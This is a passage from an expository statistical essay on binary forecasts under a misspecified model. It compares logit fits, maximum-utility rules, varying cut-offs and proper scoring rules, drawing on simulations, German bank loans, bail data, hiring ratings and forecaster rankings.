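Some of this gap probably comes from the computer search. In the second population, with equal stakes and 500 observations, the cubic maximum-utility rule earned 81% in Elliott and Lieli's simulation and only 68% in Su's. The different zero would have raised the percentage slightly, so it doesn't explain the lower result. Both studies used simulated annealing, which can miss the best rule. Su ran it with the software's default settings, so it may often have stopped too early. An exact search, such as mixed-integer programming, might have done better.

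Su also fitted a support vector machine, using the hinge loss, which is easier to minimise, and cubic polynomials. In the first population it could therefore produce the same decisions as the cubic maximum-utility rule, and it earned 93%. In the second population it did very badly, because minimising the ordinary hinge loss finds the points where p(x) crosses 0.5, and this user needed the points where it crosses 0.75.

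The choice of penalty also mattered. In the second population, a penalty that is valid for any distribution of the data never selected the cubic in 500 samples, even though only the cubic could make every decision correctly. Cross-validation selected the cubic more often than the penalised rules in most of the simulations, but earned less than they did.

An analyst who doesn't know whether the cubic logit is correct can use these figures to judge the risk. With 1,000 observations, choosing the penalised rule instead would lose 25 points in the first population but gain 12 points in the second with equal stakes and 28 with unequal ones. The better choice depends on how plausible each kind of population is, which can't be determined from two artificial examples. In the first, an analyst could easily find a correct logit, while in the second, the probability of the outcome rises, falls and rises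 again. Many real relationships are probably between the two in difficulty.

### The right index with the wrong link

Neither population isolates the effect of an ordinary wrong link, meaning one that rises steadily but has a different shape from the logistic curve. To get an idea of its size, suppose the only covariate, x, has a standard normal distribution and the true curve is a probit, p(x) = Φ(x). With unlimited data, the fitted logit is Λ(1.70x). It reaches 0.25 at x = −0.65, where the true probability is 0.259, so the fisherman would act when the true probability exceeded 0.259 instead of 0.25.

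Now suppose the true curve is an asymmetric one, the complementary log-log p(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(x − 0.37)), which is again about 0.5 at x = 0. The limiting logit then has index 0.125 + 1.47x. The table gives the true probability at which each user would start to act when relying on the logit.

| User's cut-off | True curve is a probit | True curve is a complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.082 |
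| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.260 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| 0.75 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.991 |

In all ten cases, the average regret is no more than 0.001 per unit of stakes, compared with 0.031 for the linear logit in Elliott and Lieli's first population. In the probit case, regret is about 0.00004 or less at every cut-off in the table. For users with moderate cut-offs, the choice between these common links makes little difference.

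At extreme cut-offs, small losses can still be large relative to the benefit of a forecast. If the true curve is a complementary log-log, a user with a cut-off of 0.95 who relies on the logit loses 43% of the benefit that knowing p(x) would give over never acting. A user with a cut-off of 0.05 would do better to always act than to follow the logit. Fewer than 0.5% of cases have a true risk below 5%, so always acting is almost perfect. Following the logit would mean not acting in 1.8% of cases, and about three quarters of those decisions would be wrong. Even if the true curve is a probit, a user with a more extreme cut-off of 0.01 who relied on the logit would act whenever the true risk exceeded 0.0034, and would lose 43% of the benefit that knowing p(x) would give over always acting.

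Logit and probit can make more wrong decisions at moderate cut-offs when the true curve is less regular. In *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, Lieli and White draw a true curve that crosses the cut-off once but has several bends, where a probit has only one. They generate a large sample in which x is equally likely to take any value between −3 and 6. A probit fitted by maximum likelihood gives the wrong decision for x between about 0.75 and 2.5, or 19% of cases. A probit fitted to maximize the payoff crosses the cut-off almost exactly where the true curve does, even though it fits poorly elsewhere. Lieli and White don't calculate payoffs for this example, so it doesn't show how much the wrong decisions reduce the payoff.

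With one covariate and a single crossing, an analyst could also correct these errors by retuning the cut-off on past data, as described earlier.

### A bank's profits

Lieli and White also compared the methods on real loans to 1,000 customers of a German bank in the early 1980s, 300 of whom defaulted. The loans were small, from 250 to about 18,000 Deutschmarks (DM). For each loan, they calculated the profit from lending compared with buying a government bond. The cut-off, which is the lowest probability of repayment at which lending pays, varies from loan to loan.

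On their assumptions, a one-year loan of DM 1,500 earns 4.8 percentage points more than the bond if the customer repays, and loses 17.5% if not. The bank should therefore lend when the probability of repayment exceeds 79%. For a one-year loan of DM 10,000, they assume the bank recovers only half the money after a default, and the cut-off rises to 92%.

Lieli and White compared three rules for approving loans. The first was a logit with a single cut-off, set so that it approved as many loans in the fitting sample as the second rule. The second used the same logit with the correct cut-off for each loan. The third was a linear maximum-utility rule with the same cut-offs as the second. All three used the loan's size and length, an approximate interest rate, and the customer's credit history and checking account balance. They fitted the rules to 600 randomly chosen loans, tested them on the other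 400 and repeated this 250 times.

| Average profit per applicant (DM) | Loans used for fitting | New loans |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, one cut-off | 10.40 | −4.30 |
| Logit, varying cut-off | 19.60 | 9.41 |
| Maximum-utility rule, varying cut-off | 51.21 | 16.12 |

On new loans, the maximum-utility rule earned 71% more than the logit with the same cut-offs. But of the total gain of DM 20.42 per applicant over the first rule, DM 13.71 came from varying the cut-off while keeping the logit. A bank making only one change would have done better to vary the cut-off, which is also much easier than replacing the logit.

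The maximum-utility rule earned more than the logit with varying cut-offs, even though 85.7% of the customers it approved repaid on new loans, compared with 86.9% for the logit. It must have done better on the loans with more money at stake, which a comparison of default rates alone would miss.

The lead of DM 6.71 over the logit with varying cut-offs might be larger, smaller or absent with other loans. Lieli and White report that the result depended on which 600 loans they used for fitting, and they give only averages over the 250 repetitions. Every repetition also drew on the same 1,000 loans, so we can learn little from the averages about results with a different 1,000.

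The profits depend on assumed interest and recovery rates. The data don't include interest rates, so Lieli and White assumed a rate ten percentage points above the yield on a government bond. They also assumed that the share of a defaulted loan the bank could recover fell from 95% for the smallest loans to 50% for the largest. These assumptions determine the cut-offs, so they may have affected how much the varying cut-offs appeared to help.

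Two details of the design complicate the comparison between estimators. Lieli and White chose the customer covariates with a preliminary logit fitted to all 1,000 loans, including those later used for testing. This probably favoured the logit, if it favoured any method. They also assume that the linear maximum-utility rule and the logit can produce the same decisions. That is true with a single cut-off, but not when the cut-off varies, because the logit compares a curved function of the index with the cut-off, while the linear rule compares the index itself. Part of the difference in profits could therefore come from the form of the rule.

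Finally, the sample includes only people the bank had already lent to, and all three rules would have turned down more than half of them. The relationship between credit history and repayment might have been different among applicants the bank had rejected, so the results apply most directly to decisions about whether to lend again to an existing customer.

### Bail decisions and job applications

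Another option is to keep the logistic loss but weight each past case by the cost of getting it wrong. *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (Babii, Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops this method for logits and for machine-learning methods such as boosting and neural networks. For the fisherman, a stormy day would get a weight of 300 and a calm day 100, and he would stay ashore whenever the fitted index was above zero. The method is as easy to compute as an ordinary logit, so it can handle far more covariates than a direct search.

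If the logit is correct and the cut-off is constant, weighting leads in the limit to the same decisions as fitting an ordinary logit and then applying the cut-off. As with other surrogate losses, there is no such guarantee when the index is wrong. Babii and colleagues' bound on the expected regret includes a term for how far the best model in the class falls short under the logistic loss, and that term doesn't shrink as the data grow. In Elliott and Lieli's first population, the two errors are equally serious when the cut-off is 0.5, so all the weights are equal. Weighting would therefore not change the linear logit, and its relative utility would still be 34% in the limit.

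In their simulations, Babii and colleagues find that taking unequal costs into account can lower the total cost of decisions and narrow the differences in error rates between groups. They then apply the method to pretrial release decisions, using 11,181 records from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica journalists had compiled the data to investigate racial bias in a risk score that judges used there. Babii and colleagues take the costs of detaining and releasing people from an existing cost–benefit analysis and let them vary with the defendant, the charge and the length of detention.

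The application is presented as an illustration of the method. It compares machine learning that accounts for these costs with standard machine learning that doesn't. The weights change both the fitted model and the effective cut-off, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. In the German loan data, most of the gain came from the cut-off. Measuring the harm from the likelihood itself would also require a standard model with the correct cut-off for each defendant.

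The choice of method can matter little when a logit fits reasonably well, as an example from hiring shows. Horowitz and Lee use 2,880 résumé ratings from an experiment by Kessler, Low and Sullivan, in which raters scored their interest in hiring each candidate on a ten-point scale. Horowitz and Lee treat candidates rated 5 or more as deserving a callback, and set the probability cut-off at 0.5. They sort the résumés into 12 groups, by six levels of grade point average and by whether the candidate had held an internship at a prestigious firm.

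The logit recommends callbacks for six groups. Horowitz and Lee's method, which looks for linear rules that agree with the majority rating in each group, recommends callbacks for eight. The two disagree only about candidates with an average of 3.2 and a top internship, and those with an average of 3.6 and no such internship. When Horowitz and Lee allow for sampling error, their method leaves four groups undecided, including both disputed groups. They don't compare the two rules' payoffs, but even 2,880 ratings aren't enough to show that either rule is wrong about these candidates.

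## Choosing a scoring rule when many people use the forecast

A public forecaster has to publish one probability for users who act at different cut-offs. All strictly proper scores lead to the same probabilities as the sample grows if the model is correctly specified. When the model is misspecified, different scores usually lead to different probabilities, so the choice of score affects which users get good advice.

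Those users may have opposing interests. Elliott and colleagues mention forecasts of default on student loans, where lenders prefer a false alarm to a miss and borrowers prefer the reverse. They also mention biological imports, where consumers fear admitting an invasive species and importers fear the refusal of a harmless one.

### Replacing the likelihood with another score

Maximum likelihood maximises the total log score on past data, but an analyst can maximise the total of any other strictly proper score instead. With the Brier score, this is nonlinear least squares, which minimises the sum of squared differences between the outcomes and the fitted probabilities. Elliott and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to those with the highest expected score if any dependence between observations fades over time and certain other conditions hold.

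The derivative of the expected score from earlier, (p − q)ν(q), shows how the choice matters. For a model with index z, forecast q = G(z) and link slope g(z), the limiting fit satisfies

E{ ν(q) g(z) [p(x) − q] x } = 0,

and the same equation without the last x if there is an intercept. When the model is right, p(x) − q is zero everywhere at the true weights, so the equation holds whatever ν is. All strictly proper scores then share one limit, and the only reason to prefer one is precision, which favours maximum likelihood.

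When the model is wrong, ν(q)g(z) determines how much each error counts. In a logit, g(z) is q(1 − q), which cancels the log score's weight, so all errors count equally under that score. Under the Brier score, an error at a forecast of 0.97 counts less than an eighth as much as one at 0.5. Under the boosting score, it counts almost three times as much. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) similarly finds that, for a class of losses used in machine learning, the derivative equals the log-likelihood's derivative multiplied by a function that takes the same value at z and −z.

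The table gives the limiting logit under three scores for the symmetric four-reading example, which shows how large the effect can be. At x = −1 and x = −3, the forecasts and the true probabilities are one minus those at x = 1 and x = 3.

| Score used for fitting | Slope | Forecast at x = 1 (truth 0.90) | Forecast at x = 3 (truth 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 0.97 | 0.726 | 0.949 |
| Log | 1.13 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
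| Brier | 2.15 | 0.896 | 0.998 |

The Brier fit is almost exact at x = 1 because the Brier score gives little weight to the error at x = 3. That suits a user with a cut-off of 0.80, who made mistakes with the log fit. But a user with a cut-off of 0.98, for whom the log fit worked well, now wrongly acts at x = 3. Of the three fits, only the boosting fit gives a user with a cut-off of 0.95 the right decision everywhere, but it also leads the fisherman and the restaurant owner to wrong decisions, which the other two fits don't.

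Fitting the model with a scoring rule other than the likelihood also makes the estimates less precise if the model is correct. For example, if the true curve were a logit with a slope of 1.13, the Brier fit would need about two thirds more data than maximum likelihood to estimate the slope equally well.

### When the choice makes no difference

Elliott and colleagues looked for cases in which a wrong model still has the same limit under different scores. They compared the log score with one they call As1, whose weight, 1/c, favours users with a low cut-off, c. Their model has one covariate and no intercept.

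The theorem requires three kinds of symmetry. The covariate must be as likely to equal x as −x, the true probability must satisfy p(x) = 1 − p(−x), and the model must have the same property, as a logit or probit without an intercept does. Each error at x is then matched by an equal and opposite error at −x, where the forecast is 1 − q instead of q, so only the average of ν(q) and ν(1 − q) affects the slope. For As1 this average is half of 1/[q(1 − q)], which gives the same slope as the log score.

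The theorem also requires that the model's overestimates and underestimates, suitably weighted, balance among positive values of x. This holds whenever the symmetry does, because it is then the same as the log fit's condition for a maximum.

In the 2016 abstract, Elliott and colleagues call the symmetry conditions restrictive. The conditions imply that the event happens exactly half the time, which rules out most forecasts of defaults, storms or recessions.

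Even with this symmetry, As1 and the log score can give different fits when the model has an intercept. In the four-reading example, they give the same slope if the logit has no intercept. If it has an intercept, the log score sets it to zero, while As1 gives an intercept of −0.15 and a slope of 1.09. Switching from the log score to As1 lowers the forecast at x = 1 from 0.757 to 0.720, so the restaurant owner now wrongly keeps a full staff there. The theorem also doesn't cover a change from the log to the Brier score, which almost doubled the slope in the same symmetric example.

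### Whose decisions change

Elliott and colleagues then computed the limiting slopes in four artificial populations, using a million observations for each. The third population has the same curve as Elliott and Lieli's first, p(x) = Λ(−0.5x + 0.2x³), but x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 4. The fitted model is Λ(θx). The limiting slope θ is 0.60 for the log score, 0.51 for Brier, 0.45 for spherical and 0.68 for boosting.

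A user with cut-off c acts when x exceeds ln[c/(1 − c)]/θ, so a lower slope delays action. With a cut-off of 0.8, the user should start acting at x = 2.34, but starts at 2.31 under the log fit, 2.72 under Brier, 3.08 under spherical and 2.04 under boosting. Switching from the log score changes this user's decision in 15% of cases for the spherical score, 8% for Brier and 5% for boosting. The next table gives the share of wrong decisions implied by the same slopes.

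| Cut-off | Log | Brier | Spherical | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% | 9% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.8 | under 1% | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 28% | 28% | 13% |

No score is best for all three users. The spherical score, which gives most weight to moderate cut-offs, does best at a cut-off of 0.7, and the boosting score, which gives most weight to extreme ones, does best at 0.9. The log score's near-perfect result at 0.8 is luck, because its fitted curve crosses the true one close to that level. A user with a cut-off of 0.8 who follows the spherical fit loses about 0.017 per unit of stakes on average, roughly half what a user with a cut-off of 0.5 lost by following the linear logit in Elliott and Lieli's first population.

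Asymmetric scores can give different slopes even where the symmetric ones agree. In the second design, x is symmetric but p(x) is not. The log, Brier, spherical and boosting scores all give slopes of −0.43 or −0.44, while As1 gives −0.33. As2, which has the weight 1/(1 − c) and favours high cut-offs, gives −0.64. As1 leads to more correct decisions for cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.4, and As2 for cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.8, so a forecaster can choose the score that suits a particular group of users.

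In the first design, the agreement among scores shows that the choice of score doesn't matter, but not that the decisions are right. The design uses the population from Elliott and Lieli's first simulation, and all six scores give a slope of 0.21 or 0.22. Yet every fit crosses 0.5 at x = 0, which gives the wrong decision for 63% of cases. The scores agree partly because the fitted probabilities stay between about 0.37 and 0.63, where the weights hardly vary. The log score's weight, for example, changes by less than 8%.

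The problem is partly that the logit has no intercept, so it forecasts 0.5 at x = 0 whatever its slope, and no scoring rule could have moved that crossing point. If the model had included an intercept, fitting it with a score that gave enough weight to cut-offs near 0.5 could have produced the best single cut on x.

### Fitting with the score used for evaluation

If users or employers will judge forecasts by a particular score, it makes sense to fit the model by that score too. As the sample grows indefinitely, no other way of fitting the same model can beat this "matching" on that score. But another method can do better when data are limited, because matching may produce estimates that vary more from sample to sample, even though they approach the best values for that score as data accumulate.

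Elliott and colleagues tested matching with samples like those in macroeconomics. They fitted each model to 120 observations, forecast the next one, moved the window forward by one and repeated this until they had 100 forecasts. They did this 10,000 times for each of the four designs and compared matching with maximum likelihood under five scores other than the log score. Matching scored better in more than half of the simulations for 13 of the 20 combinations of design and score. Maximum likelihood scored better more often for six, and the two were level for one.

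Matching had its clearest advantage in the third design, where it did better in 82% of simulations for the spherical score, 80% for As1 and 75% for Brier. The matching estimates in that design were centered on a better value and varied less. In the fourth design, matching for the spherical score did better in only 52% of simulations, because its slope estimate varied far more than the maximum likelihood estimate.

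These percentages show how often matching won, but not by how much. In the first design, matching won in 76% of simulations for the Brier score, although the two methods gave nearly the same slopes. Elliott and colleagues suspect that the improvement in such cases was marginal. A forecaster deciding whether to abandon standard software would need to know how large the gain is.

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, examined why fitting a model by the score used to evaluate it sometimes brings no benefit. They forecast the distribution of a simulated financial return, a continuous outcome, using a model that assumed normal shocks when the true process had much fatter tails. To judge forecasts of large losses, they used a score that measures accuracy only in the lowest tenth of returns. Fitting by that score gave an average of −0.520, better than the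 −0.568 from fitting by the log score and the −0.957 from fitting by a score aimed at large gains.

They then fixed the model's average return at zero. The three fits now scored −0.565, −0.568 and −0.564, so the fit aimed at large losses no longer predicted them better than the other two. The model could not shift its forecast towards either tail, so the choice of score made little difference. A logit without an intercept is similarly restricted at a cut-off of 0.5, and the remedy in both cases is a more flexible model.

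A more flexible model can also remove the need to fit by the same score used to judge the forecasts. Martin and colleagues combined three simple models and found that, with normal or fat-tailed shocks, fitting by the log score did best on every measure they used. The combination was close enough to the truth that estimating its weights precisely mattered more than which score the fit targeted, especially since they used only 50 observations at a time. With skewed shocks, which none of the models could reproduce, fitting by the relevant tail score helped again.

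Even a real gain from matching may be hard to detect. In the fat-tailed example, about 20 forecasts were enough to show that a model fitted for large losses predicted them better than one fitted for large gains. It took more than 1,500 forecasts to show that the same model also predicted large losses better than the log-score fit.

### Maximising the users' total payoff

A forecaster who is free to choose the scoring rule could base it on the users' decisions. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2010), in *Optimal binary prediction for group decision making*, propose "maximum welfare estimation" for a group whose members face different yes-or-no decisions about the same outcome. This method sets the model's weights to maximise the group's total payoff when each member applies their own cut-off to the published probability.

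Suppose the fisherman, with a cut-off of 0.25, and two other users, with cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.95, have equal stakes and rely on the same logit in the four-reading example. No logit leads all three to the right decision at every reading. To keep the fisherman at sea at x = −1 and make the second user act at x = 1, the forecast must rise so steeply between those readings that it reaches about 0.98 at x = 3. The third user then acts there, although the chance of a storm is only 0.92.

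The best compromise is to mislead the third user, who then loses 0.0075 per unit of stakes on average. Misleading the second would cost 0.025, and misleading the fisherman 0.0375. But if the third user's stakes were more than three and a third times the second user's, a flatter curve that misled the second user instead would give a higher total payoff. The calculation treats a euro as equally valuable to everyone, so a forecaster who cares more about lives at sea than restaurant takings would need different weights.

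If only a few known users rely on the forecast, their total payoff jumps as the model's coefficients change, which brings back the search problems of the maximum-utility estimator. For a large population, the total payoff becomes smooth and is a proper score that weights each cut-off by the stakes of the users who have that cut-off.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu derive conditions under which maximum likelihood or nonlinear least squares gives the socially best forecast in the limit, even when the model is wrong. The simplest cases follow from how the two scores weight the cut-offs. Least squares gives the best forecast when the population's stakes are spread evenly over all cut-offs. Maximum likelihood does so when the stakes at cut-off c are proportional to 1/[c(1 − c)], at least over the range where the forecasts can mislead someone.

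Few forecasters know this distribution. They may have only a rough idea that most of the harm comes from missed storms, or that most users have cut-offs below 0.4. Elliott and colleagues leave the choice of weights open, and note that the reasons for it may be social, political or economic. But they stress that being able to apply any cut-off to a probability forecast doesn't make the forecast neutral between users.

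### Tailoring the score to a range of cut-offs

A forecaster with a rough idea of the users' cut-offs can choose weights to suit. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use the family

ν(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting both α and β to 0 gives the log score, 1 gives Brier, and −1/2 gives boosting. When both are positive, the weights have mean α/(α + β) and become more concentrated as α + β grows. For a fleet of fishermen with cut-offs around 0.25, α = 1 and β = 3 would give weights with a standard deviation of 0.19, while α = 10 and β = 30 would reduce it to 0.07. As α and β rise further in the same ratio, fitting approaches the maximum-utility estimator for a single cut-off.

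Buja and colleagues illustrate the method with an example that David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti devised. Two covariates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true probability depends only on the angle around the origin, rising from 0 along one axis to 1 along the other. The boundary between acting and not acting is a straight line through the origin, with a different slope for each cut-off. A logit with a linear index can match any one of these lines but not several at once, because its boundaries for different cut-offs are always parallel.

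With 4,000 simulated cases, the ordinary logit's boundary for a cut-off of 0.3 was almost parallel to the true boundary for 0.5. A logit fitted with weights concentrated around 0.3 came close to the true boundary for 0.3. Retuning the cut-off, the simple repair described earlier, would have shifted the ordinary logit's line without changing its slope.

Buja and colleagues also tried tailoring on medical records of 724 Pima Indian women, some with diabetes. They split the records at random into training and test sets 400 times, fitting an ordinary logit on half of the splits and a logit tailored to a cut-off of 0.9 on the other half. The tailored fits had clearly lower costs at a cut-off of 0.95 and slightly higher costs at 0.5. At 0.9, the cut-off they were designed for, their advantage was borderline. Because all the splits reused the same patients, the significance test shows only that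 the difference wasn't an accident of the splitting, not that it would recur with other patients.

Hand and Vinciotti's own method fits a logit, gives more weight to cases whose estimated probability is near the cut-off, refits, and repeats. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to maximising a proper score with a bell-shaped ν centred on the cut-off.

*Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes* (Vinciotti and Hand, 2003) compared this local fitting with ordinary logistic regression on three sets of British credit data. They covered 21,618 personal loans, of which 11% went bad, 782 credit card customers, and 6,892 borrowers already in default. Both methods used the correct cut-off for each ratio of costs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the fit. The local method generally had lower costs, but not at every cut-off. It also keeps the simple weighted sum that banks like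 in a scorecard.

That comparison used a new local fit for each cut-off, which a bank can do for its own decisions. A public forecaster could publish a separate estimate for each group of users. Buja and colleagues show that, under the same score and with the best possible fits, separate models do at least as well on average as one model for everyone. But the boundaries of separately fitted models can cross. On some days, one model would then estimate the risk to be above 0.5 and another below 0.3, and the forecaster would have to explain why.

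Tailoring also makes fitting harder. A logit's log-likelihood has a single peak, but its total Brier score can have several, and so can scores with more concentrated weights. Suppose pressure rises sharply on 5% of days and falls sharply on another 5%, and the chance of a storm is 0.9 after either and 0.05 otherwise. The likelihood peaks only at a constant forecast of 0.135, but the Brier score has two equally high peaks. One fit gives a high chance of a storm after sharp rises and almost none after sharp falls, and the other does the reverse. So a misspecified model can have two best fits even under a strictly proper score, and software may return either.

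Buja and colleagues think the instability is manageable if the fitted curve is flatter than the true one around the cut-off, and suggest shrinking the slopes slightly to make sure it is. They also suggest using cross-validation to choose how concentrated the weights should be. They expect tailoring to help simple models most, because a flexible model can fit well at all cut-offs at once.

### Judging other people's forecasts

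The same choice arises when an organisation ranks forecasters instead of fitting a model. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who gave probabilities for the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The rankings under the Brier and log scores had a correlation of only 0.15. One volunteer came third under the Brier score and last under the log score, because some of that volunteer's very confident forecasts were wrong.

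The choice of scoring rule can also affect conclusions about forecasting methods, including how strong the evidence for the wisdom of crowds looks. Among 624 volunteers, the average forecast beat 519 individuals on the Brier score, but only 333 on the score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which gives most weight to low cut-offs. The average was good at predicting that things would stay as they were, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that then happened, which this second score penalizes heavily.

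Merkle and Steyvers recommend first setting the mean of the weights, α/(α + β), according to how serious false alarms are relative to misses. In their data, the concentration of the weights made little difference when this mean was between about 0.2 and 0.8, but it could matter when the mean was more extreme.

Their advice applies only when α and β are positive, which excludes the log score. This matters because the log and Brier scores both treat high and low cut-offs alike, yet they ranked the ten volunteers very differently. An organisation that expects forecasts close to 0 or 1 therefore has to decide both which kind of error is worse and how severely to penalise confident mistakes. If it doesn't need a single ranking, it can plot the results over a range of scoring rules, as they also suggest.
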